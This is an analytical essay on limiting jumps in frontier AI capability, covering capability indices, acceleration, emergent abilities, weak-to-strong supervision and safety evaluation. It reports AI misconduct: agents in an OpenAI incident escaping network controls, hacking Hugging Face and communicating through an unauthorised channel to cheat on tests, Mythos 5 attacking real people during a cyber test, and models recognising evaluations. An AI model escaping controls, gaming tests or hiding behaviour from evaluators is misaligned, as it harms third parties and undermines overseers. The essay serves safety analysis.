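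Stretching the scale changes models' scores, but not their order or the dates on which the best models reached a given level of capability. Those dates can be used to measure a jump. Suppose a trailing developer goes from a model at 130 points to one at 150. According to Epoch AI's table, the best models first passed 130 in May 2024 and reached 150 in August 2025, so this developer has covered in one release what took the frontier over fourteen months. A model that sets a record has no such date, so its jump has to be estimated by extending the trend beyond the last known point, and that estimate depends on the scale's spacing. The resulting error is probably tolerable over a few months, because any smooth scale is nearly linear over a short enough distance. It could be very large over several years' worth of progress, which is the sort of jump that matters most for the rule.

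Ranks alone can't replace the points, because they don't show the size of an improvement. A company could release the same improvement all at once or in a hundred small steps. Under a limit of "one rank at a time", the single release would count as the smaller change, because it moves up one rank instead of a hundred.

Kinniment and colleagues also raise the practical difficulty that models are getting harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, too short for models that were improving so fast. Longer tasks are expensive because someone has to spend days on each to establish how long it takes a human. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who took part, which leaves fewer human results to measure against. The results still support the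 claim that a model is at least a certain amount better at this kind of work, but they give much weaker support to the claim that a jump was no larger than d, which is what a developer would have to show.

The companies often have better evidence, but outsiders may be unable to use it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessors had unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative so that competitors wouldn't see it. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

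## Whether capability rises smoothly or in sudden leaps

A new model may be far ahead of existing ones because of a breakthrough, because the whole field has sped up, or because its developer waited a long time before releasing it. Measuring the gap between two models does not show which of these caused it. People call all of these cases "jumps", and they also use the word when a model suddenly acquires one particular ability.

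The table separates the four cases using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on the assumption that the best score normally rises by 14 points a year.

| What happens | Example | Would more frequent releases make the steps smaller? |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity: one model lands well above the trend | Three months after the last record, a model beats it by 15 points instead of 3.5 | No, if a single training run produced the whole gain |
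| Faster trend | The best score starts to rise by 28 points a year, so quarterly steps grow from 3.5 to 7 | Yes |
| Sudden appearance of one ability | The index rises by 3.5 points as usual, but the model can do something that no earlier model could | Only if a model in between would have shown the ability half-formed |
| Large step along a smooth trend | A developer waits a year and releases a model 14 points stronger | Yes |

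A limit on capability jumps restricts only how much more capable a new model is than existing ones, so it can forbid a release even when capability has risen smoothly. It can also allow a release in which one ability has appeared suddenly, because that ability may hardly change an index built from many benchmarks.

### Step size on a smooth trend

If the best score rises steadily by r points a year and developers release a new model every t years, each step is

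Δ = r × t

At 14 points a year, each release would improve on the last by 3.5 points if releases are quarterly, 7 if half-yearly and 14 if yearly. The rate is uncertain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year, which would make the quarterly improvement about 4.2 points.

By the same formula, the longest interval between leading models that keeps each step within a limit of d points is d / r. With a limit of 5 points and a trend of 14 points a year, somebody has to release a new leading model at least every 4.3 months, or the next one on the trend will be too large a step. If the trend doubles, the interval shrinks to just over two months.

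Two releases show why the size of a step and whether it is a discontinuity need separate treatment. In Epoch AI's table of scores for models up to the end of 2025, the largest step between consecutive records since the start of 2023 is GPT-4, released in March 2023 with a score 7.2 points above that of GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 was a year old by then. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score became 90% faster in April 2024, so if the recent rate is 14 points a year, the earlier rate was about 7. GPT-4 was therefore a big step but roughly on trend. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was a smaller step of 5.9 points, but it came only three months after the previous record, when the old trend would have produced about 2. The GPT-4 comparison is rough because the score for GPT-3.5 is very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 104 to 122.

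The size of a jump also depends on the baseline. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat the best public model of November 2025 by 3.7 points, but it beat Google's own previous best, from five months earlier, by 7.8, because competitors had released stronger models in between. When several developers take turns releasing the best model, the public sees smaller steps than each company's own staff do.

### How often technologies leap

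For evidence on real discontinuities, some researchers have turned to the history of other technologies. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reported on a search through 37 technological trends. The group measured a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. If a new record is Δ above the old one, the earlier trend was r a year and t years have passed, the size of the discontinuity is

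Δ / r − t

AI Impacts found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a hundred years ahead of its previous course. They include the transatlantic telegraph of 1858, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than its predecessors. Several of these replaced an old method instead of improving it. The telegraph, for example, used a cable to carry messages across the Atlantic faster than any ship could.

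Ten events in 37 trends is a lower rate than it may sound, because many of the trends covered centuries of records. The group also chose some of the trends because people had suggested that they contained a discontinuity, so an average technology probably leaps less often than these did.

The threshold is also too high to be useful for AI. By the same formula, o1 was about six months ahead of the old trend, which is negligible on a scale of centuries. Even a two-year discontinuity would be tiny by AI Impacts' standard, but at 14 ECI points a year it would amount to 28 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The historical record is evidence against AI leaping a century ahead overnight, but it can't rule out the much smaller leaps that a limit on jumps is meant to prevent.

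### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plans rely on an assumption that Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call approximate continuity. Under this assumption, general AI capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps if inputs such as computation and research effort increase fairly gradually. This lets the researchers plan for what models might do over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. They concede that if developers went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, there would very likely be a major problem that nobody had foreseen.

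Two claims support the assumption. The first is that very large discontinuities are uncommon in technology generally, which is roughly what AI Impacts found. The second is that AI has so far improved fairly smoothly as its inputs grew, for which the best evidence concerns pretraining loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that loss falls along a power law as developers increase computation, data or model size, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about the same percentage.

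The assumption that capability rises smoothly applies only to general capability, so a model could still acquire one dangerous ability abruptly. It also depends on inputs growing gradually. A company that multiplied its training computation by a hundred in one run should expect a large jump in capability, even if capability rises smoothly with computation.

Most importantly for a rule about releases, the assumption does not limit how much capability can rise in a given period of time. Shah and colleagues explicitly allow for a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. If automated researchers came to do a year's worth of today's research in a month, capability could rise just as smoothly per unit of research as before, yet models released a month apart would differ by 14 points. Users and regulators would then have one month to deal with changes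 that used to be spread over twelve.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022 a debate began over whether individual abilities improve as smoothly as the loss does. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Nobody could have predicted this improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' flat scores.

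Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied the following year, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the sharp rise often comes from the scoring method. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the right one, the improvement was gradual.

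A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a problem's answer has 20 digits, and each model in a series is half as likely as the previous one to get any one digit wrong. If a model gets each digit wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability (1 − e)^20.

| Model | Chance of error on each digit | Chance that the whole answer is right |
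|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.004% |
| B | 20% | 1.2% |
| C | 10% | 12% |
| D | 5% | 36% |
| E | 2.5% | 60% |

A tester who saw only models A and B would reasonably conclude that neither could do the problem. Two models later, the success rate is 36%, even though the error rate has only halved with each model. If the tester had known the first two models' error rates, they could have predicted this rise.

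The jump is still real for the people affected by it. Someone who needs a correct 20-digit number gets almost no use from model B, and a computer program with one serious mistake may not run at all. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sharp rise in success need not reflect a sharp change inside the model, which is encouraging for forecasters but much less so for people who have to deal with the effects of that rise.

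The scoring method doesn't explain every sudden leap. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes at equal pretraining loss. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even with scores that give partial credit. Forecasting the loss at which an ability appears might therefore be useful, but a developer usually learns this value from a model that has already passed it.

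In a later paper, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models directly on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier than it otherwise would. By tracking how much earlier it appeared, they could predict emergence in models with up to four times as much training computation. This would help forecasters with a modest step, but a jump much larger than fourfold would be outside the tested range.

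Other results from 2025 are less encouraging. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, re-examined existing data on how performance grows with scale and found the expected smooth relationship in only 39% of cases. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Rosie Zhao and colleagues, identified chance in training as another source of surprise. The researchers trained many copies of the same small model, differing only in their random starting points. Some copies learned a skill well and others hardly learned it, and larger models were more likely to learn it well. That likelihood changed gradually, but a company that trains one very large model gets only one result and may see the ability arrive all at once.

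Forecasts of general capability are considerably more accurate. Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 openly available reasoning models, released over 18 months, using only the loss of the base model and the release date. The fit accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. A developer could use a formula like this to estimate roughly how capable its next model will be overall, but would still have little idea which new abilities it will have.

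OpenAI's own forecast has the same limitation, since it predicts roughly when new capabilities will appear but doesn't identify which ones testers should look for. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

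### Evidence that progress has sped up

The evidence for a faster trend is much stronger than the evidence for any isolated leap. Epoch AI reports a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

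In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It repeatedly fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted later data. On the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The change in 2024 was thus both a one-off jump and the start of a faster trend.

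The fourth measure, which Epoch AI built from a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, and developers have not been training them for these conditions. The speed-up could therefore be confined to the kinds of work that developers have targeted. But there is only a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might also have missed a real change.

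Pretraining shows a separate break two years later. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss began falling seven times faster in February 2026, going from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156. At the new rate, the loss falls about as much in nine months as it did in five years at the old one. They note that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by the same percentage, so the absolute gains should get smaller as the loss shrinks.

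These two breaks concern different stages of training. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in 2024 and 2025, while its finished models improved quickly. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3. Loss falling seven times as fast therefore does not mean that finished models improve seven times as fast.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports this concern but doubts it. One worry is that OpenAI measured loss on computer code. If it trained its recent models on more code, they would predict code better without having improved as much on other text. Ivanov's results count somewhat against this, because the losses of the open models correlate strongly whether he measures them on code, web pages or miscellaneous text. But his results can't settle the question for OpenAI's models, which outsiders can't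 test this way.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the capability scores of Anthropic's models have been rising about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single leap with the model Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster rise.

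Part of the leap may still be real. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether progress only sped up, or sped up by less and also jumped. The difference matters for the next release because a jump might not happen again, while a faster trend would make every later step larger.

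### Why progress sped up

METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing more of the research. Cotra calculates how much faster the researchers would then have to be working. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If both had been contributing equally and computation kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve three times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra allows for it improving two to three times as fast.

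The calculation next accounts for the computation researchers need to test their ideas. If labour and computation matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, since each new improvement is harder to find than the last, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is suggestive, but the calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't confirm this. People are also not very good at judging how much faster a tool makes them.

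The largest quantitative challenge to METR's figure concerns the computation used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If a company doubles both labour and computation, progress doubles, with labour contributing a factor of about 1.46 and computation about 1.37. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would have good reason to buy them more computation too. Counting this purchase reduces the share that AI explains from 80% to less than half. The two estimates are closer than they look, because on this account the company bought the extra chips because of AI's help. They differ more over what could slow progress, since a company can run out of chips even if its AI researchers keep improving.

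A rival explanation gives almost no role to AI systems doing research. Late in 2026, the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) pointed out that the 2024 break in the ECI reflected only OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when they too began to improve about twice as fast. Each company sped up once, and the obvious cause in 2024 was reinforcement learning, because AI agents were not yet good enough to do much research. Perhaps reinforcement learning also caused Anthropic's later speedup.

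Epoch AI's table supports the first part of this. OpenAI's best score rose by about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then by 17.5 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Anthropic's rose by nearly 12 a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus and by 12.5 a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, with no sign of a break in 2024. The early scores are imprecise, but the contrast is large. The second part is more doubtful. Matching one company's acceleration to another's does not show that they had the same cause, and METR had access to internal evidence that is not reflected in the public scores.

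If reinforcement learning is the main cause, some of the speed-up should be temporary, because developers can't keep expanding this stage very quickly for long once it uses a large share of the computation. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, multiplying it by ten adds only 9% to the total. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

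Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. Anyone who accepts that progress is faster but doubts that AI researchers are responsible has to conclude that each unit of effort now yields more than it used to. That conclusion offers sceptics little reassurance. It also somewhat weakens the continuity assumption, which holds that gradual inputs will keep the steps in capability moderate.

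The simplest explanation for the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss is a backlog of research. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months after Spud. That was enough time for another very large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. On this account, OpenAI applied ordinary human research all at once and then used computation it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations should have to be better than this one.

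Better training data could also have contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and text collections publicly available in each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, far fewer than training a frontier model takes, so the proportions may differ at OpenAI.

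METR could not settle which of these causes matters most. Its researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about how to combine the evidence, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI automation, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses in OpenAI's graph plotted against training computation, which OpenAI did not publish. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in losses came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

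The next few models should help distinguish between the explanations. If OpenAI was working through a backlog of unused research and spare computation, its loss should fall more slowly once that backlog is gone. If AI systems now do much of the research, the loss could keep falling at its present rate or faster. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI already has an internal model with a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a slowdown had not obviously begun when OpenAI last published a measurement.

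## Whether safety evidence carries over a large jump

Whatever makes the next model much stronger than the last, its developer has to judge its safety largely from experience with weaker ones. The technical case against large jumps is that this experience becomes a worse guide as the gap widens. It has three premises:

1. Tests and safeguards that worked on current models say less about a new model the further it lies beyond them.
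2. People and weaker models supervise a stronger model less well as the gap between them grows.
3. Faults that come to light while models are weaker do less harm, and developers can correct them before they build stronger models.

Supporters also argue that institutions and defenders need time between steps, but that argument could be right even if these premises were wrong.

### Predicting past the tested range

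Suppose a developer has built five models at equal intervals of capability and measured how often each one's safeguards fail. It draws the best-fitting straight line through the results and uses the line to predict the failure rate of a stronger model. The standard error of that prediction at capability x is

s × √(1 + 1/5 + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where xᵢ are the capabilities of the five models, x̄ is their average, and s is the residual standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a measurement from the line. The last term reflects uncertainty about the line's slope, which matters more the further the line extends.

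If the five models have capabilities 1 to 5, the average is 3 and the squared deviations from it sum to 10. For a model at 6, one step ahead, the standard error is √2.1 × s, or about 1.45 s. For a model at 11, six steps ahead, it is √7.6 × s, or about 2.76 s. The standard error nearly doubles, which may seem a small increase for a prediction six times as far ahead.

But the formula assumes that the trend stays straight. Suppose it bends slightly, adding to the failure rate a quarter of a percentage point times the square of the number of steps from the middle model. All five measurements would still lie within half a point of the fitted line, and the developer would probably take the difference for noise. The line would underestimate the failure rate by 1.75 points one step ahead and by 15.5 points six steps ahead. If the developer had also built and tested the five models in between, it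 could fit a line to those and underestimate the sixth model's failure rate by only 1.75 points.

Doubt about whether safety evidence carries over a large jump is a reason to test intermediate models, but not necessarily to deploy them. A company whose latest release is model 5 could build models 6 to 10, study them in private and release only model 11. Deployment would mostly add evidence about rare faults and inventive users. A fault that occurs once in a million tasks has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but it would occur about ten times a day in a product that handled ten million tasks a day.

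Developers rely on experience with earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) that nobody has noticed. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with previous Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely. Others concern the training process and direct tests of the models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, assesses this part of the report. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of it, so they could check the reasoning more easily than the measurements.

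Experience with existing models is a better guide when a new model's capabilities fall within the range the developer already knows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the model's safety tests, notes that the company already had more capable models. It rates the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

The published results do not show that measured behaviour gets worse when capability jumps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld, may have been a leap above the company's earlier trend. Yet according to *Overview*, an online summary of its system card, it did better than all its predecessors on essentially every measure of safety and alignment. The rate of destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. When Anthropic later launched Mythos 5, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar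 to Claude Opus 4.8's.

It is unclear how much such results prove. In July 2026, during a cyber security test by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A low overall score had not ruled this out. But the researchers found similar results in other companies' models, so there is little reason to attribute the behaviour to the size of Anthropic's jump in capability.

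Tests may also become less informative because models recognise them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema collects Anthropic's figures on how often a model both treated a simulated situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. An AI judge found signs of this in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a good result for Mythos 5.2 is harder to compare with a good result for Opus 5. The rise has been gradual so far, which has helped testers see it coming. With a much larger jump in capability, a test could stop working before anyone noticed it becoming less informative.

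### Supervising a stronger model

Reinforcement learning from human ratings works only if the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Once a model writes programs that its raters can't follow, they may reward code that merely looks right. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as a model becomes more capable relative to its overseer, especially when the model works at machine speed and scale. They therefore plan to use AI systems to help supervise.

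In 2023, researchers at OpenAI devised an experiment on this problem in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. They had it answer new questions, inevitably with some mistakes, and trained a much larger model on those answers alone. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. If W is the small model's accuracy, S the accuracy of the large model with weak supervision and C its accuracy with correct answers, the share of the performance gap that weak supervision recovers is

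(S − W) / (C − W)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model scores 75% when trained on the small model's answers, and the large model could have scored 90% if trained on correct answers. Weak supervision has then recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. If the large model had copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

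The researchers used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested them on 22 sets of language questions, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers a person will prefer. They also tried bootstrapping, in which a model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, and so on.

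| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student model | Several small steps instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | About half, for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Recovered more | Slightly better |
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% at best across small gaps, near zero with the weakest supervisors | Recovered less | Clearly better |
| Reward modelling | Roughly 10% | Little benefit, and the share was low even across small gaps | No better |

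Only the chess results clearly fit the premise that supervision gets worse as the gap grows. On language questions, a larger student did better under the same weak supervisor. Encouraging the student during training to trust its own confident answers when they contradicted the supervisor raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. In reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, weak supervision worked badly whether the gap was large or small.

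Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already has much of the ability it needs from pretraining, so the supervisor only has to indicate which task to do. That would explain why a student with more pretraining can gain more from the same flawed answers. It also limits how far the result applies to models beyond human level. The students were pretrained on huge amounts of text by people who could do these tasks, but no such text would exist for a task that no person can do. The experiment may also understate the danger of copying, because future models will probably be better at imitating human mistakes than these students were at imitating a small model's. Even so, when the gap between student and supervisor in reward modelling was large, the student often improved early in training and then got worse as it picked up the supervisor's errors.

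Later theory mostly supports this explanation. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses how a weak model's answers can draw out knowledge that a strong model already has, but it assumes that pretraining supplied that knowledge. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's error and finds that they come mainly from the weak model's quality and the training objective. It recommends against training the strong model for too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that adding more weakly labelled examples can eventually destroy the strong model's advantage over its supervisor. Earlier experiments with language models had found the same even when the capacity gap was large, so more of the same supervision isn't a dependable way to compensate for a big jump.

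The outcome of reinforcement learning also depends on more than the size of the gap. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports experiments with few examples, unreliable rewards, or stand-in rewards that can be given without knowing the correct answers. Models whose rewards rose slowly tended to learn something general, while those that quickly reached a high reward had mostly memorised. The best warning sign was reasoning steps that didn't support the model's answers, which a developer can check for before this training starts. After extra preparation, including practice on worked examples of reasoning, a small Llama model succeeded in all three conditions where it had previously failed.

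AI agents produced the most striking improvement. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem that Burns and colleagues posed. The agents worked with two small open models and a set of questions about which chat answer people prefer. They recovered 97% of the gap in five days, whereas two of the researchers had recovered 23% after seven days of tuning existing methods by hand.

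These results don't show that the problem is nearly solved. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see a score for each, but scoring requires correct answers, which nobody will have for tasks beyond human ability. The researchers also tested two of the agents' methods on new subjects, mathematics and programming. One worked on both, but the other failed on programming. When they tried another of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that the fault lay in how they extracted the model's preferences, so the idea might still work at that scale.

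In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tested oversight as a contest in which a stronger model tries to deceive or escape and a weaker one tries to stop it. Oversight generally succeeded less often as the capability gap between the two widened. Their theoretical analysis also suggests that dividing a wide gap into several smaller ones often helps, though a single step can be best when the overseen model would have the advantage even against an equally capable overseer.

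Several small steps can be riskier than one large step because supervision has to work at every small step. If it works 95% of the time at each of six steps, and the failures are independent, it works at all six only about 74% of the time. One large step would be safer if supervision across it worked more often than that. The chess and oversight results give some reason to think it usually wouldn't, but nobody has measured either probability for the training of a frontier model.

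The case for limiting jumps also depends on who supervises the new model. If people supervise it unaided, the difficulty depends on the gap between the model's ability and human ability, and reaching that level in small steps doesn't narrow the gap. If the previous model supervises, the gap is the size of the latest step, so limiting jumps directly limits the difficulty. The argument is therefore much stronger for a developer that can trust its previous model and use it to oversee the next. Another company's model may be just as capable, but the developer has less experience with it and may have no access to its internal workings, which is a further reason to count the developer's own previous model as a baseline.

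### Finding faults while they are small

The expected harm from a fault is roughly

number of tasks × chance of the fault per task × damage when it happens

Better training can make a model act destructively less often, but greater capability can increase the damage each action does. Mythos Preview's rate of destructive actions was about 31 times lower than that of the model two generations earlier. If each such action could do 100 times as much damage, the expected harm would still have roughly tripled. *Overview* reports that Anthropic used similar reasoning to call Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment risk. A fault should therefore do the least harm if it is discovered before the model is capable of causing much damage.

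The best-known recent example happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several of the company's models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal tests of their cyber security skills. Without being told to, they broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to the public GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of it, and it was running with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have.

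METR estimated that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. Their main aim was apparently to cheat on a test. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

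OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. It locked away the research model's weights, delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, and began tightening its monitoring and test isolation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that the economic damage was minimal but argues that a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months, a period that has barely begun, such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

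The incident supports the claim that faults do less harm in weaker models, but gives less support to the claim that developers will correct them in time. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They restarted the tests, and the more serious break-ins followed. During one training run that contributed to the research model, complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common, so training was making the fault worse while the company had evidence of it.

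The underlying fault, reward hacking, was also much older. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI illustrates it with a program from about ten years ago that played a boat-racing game by repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Developers had ample warning of reward hacking in systems that could do no damage, but they still hadn't eliminated it when models became capable of breaking into other companies' computers. Finding a fault early gives developers the chance to fix it, but they may fix only the examples they have seen.

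Some models are also too weak to teach much. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment, he thinks, would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models show many of the faults that concern researchers. If he is right, small steps are most valuable in the range where models are capable enough to misbehave in revealing ways but cannot yet do irreparable harm. Amodei runs a company that competes with OpenAI and sells models in this range, so it would be better to have someone else's judgement too. AISI found that several companies' models behaved like Mythos 5, which at least suggests that the useful faults are not confined to one developer.

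### The level reached or the size of the step

Someone could accept all three premises and still think that a limit on jumps restricts the wrong thing, because danger may depend on how capable a model is rather than how much it improves on its predecessor. The limit would have obstructed the move from a program that writes broken sentences to one that can explain a biology textbook, an enormous jump that gave a would-be terrorist little that a library didn't. It would permit a later model that was only slightly better than its predecessor, even if that model could correct the last mistake in a plan for a weapon.

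Releasing models in small steps could make a dangerous release easier to justify if a developer compares each model only with the one before. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, for instance, includes a section on how the model changes the analysis in the most recent risk report. This is efficient for a modest update, but it carries forward any mistake in the earlier analysis.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a case that shows the difficulty. Anthropic had teams of experts work on biology problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' submissions would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. The two models are only two points apart on Anthropic's general index. Mythos 5.2 still made frequent errors of judgement, and no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic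 decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

Mowshowitz agrees with that decision and thinks this small improvement probably didn't make the crucial difference, but adds, "The frog continues to boil." At some point, a model or a clever user will overcome the remaining weaknesses, and Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic's method will detect that step change in advance. Mowshowitz also asks what result would have triggered the threshold. Staying within a limit on general capability offers little assurance that a model hasn't crossed the threshold if even the developer can't say clearly where that threshold is.

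On this view, the sensible rule is a capability threshold, which lets a company make a large but harmless advance. A limit on jumps would burden that company without making anyone safer, and a patient developer could still reach a dangerous level through a series of small advances.

Supporters can concede nearly all of this and reply that the two rules guard against different errors. A threshold protects people against a danger that someone has identified, placed on a scale and learned to test for. A limit on jumps is meant for cases where some of that work is wrong or missing, including cases where nobody has thought of the danger. If an unforeseen danger grows fairly smoothly with general capability, which the approximate continuity assumption doesn't guarantee, a small step limits how much it can have grown since people last had a chance to notice it.

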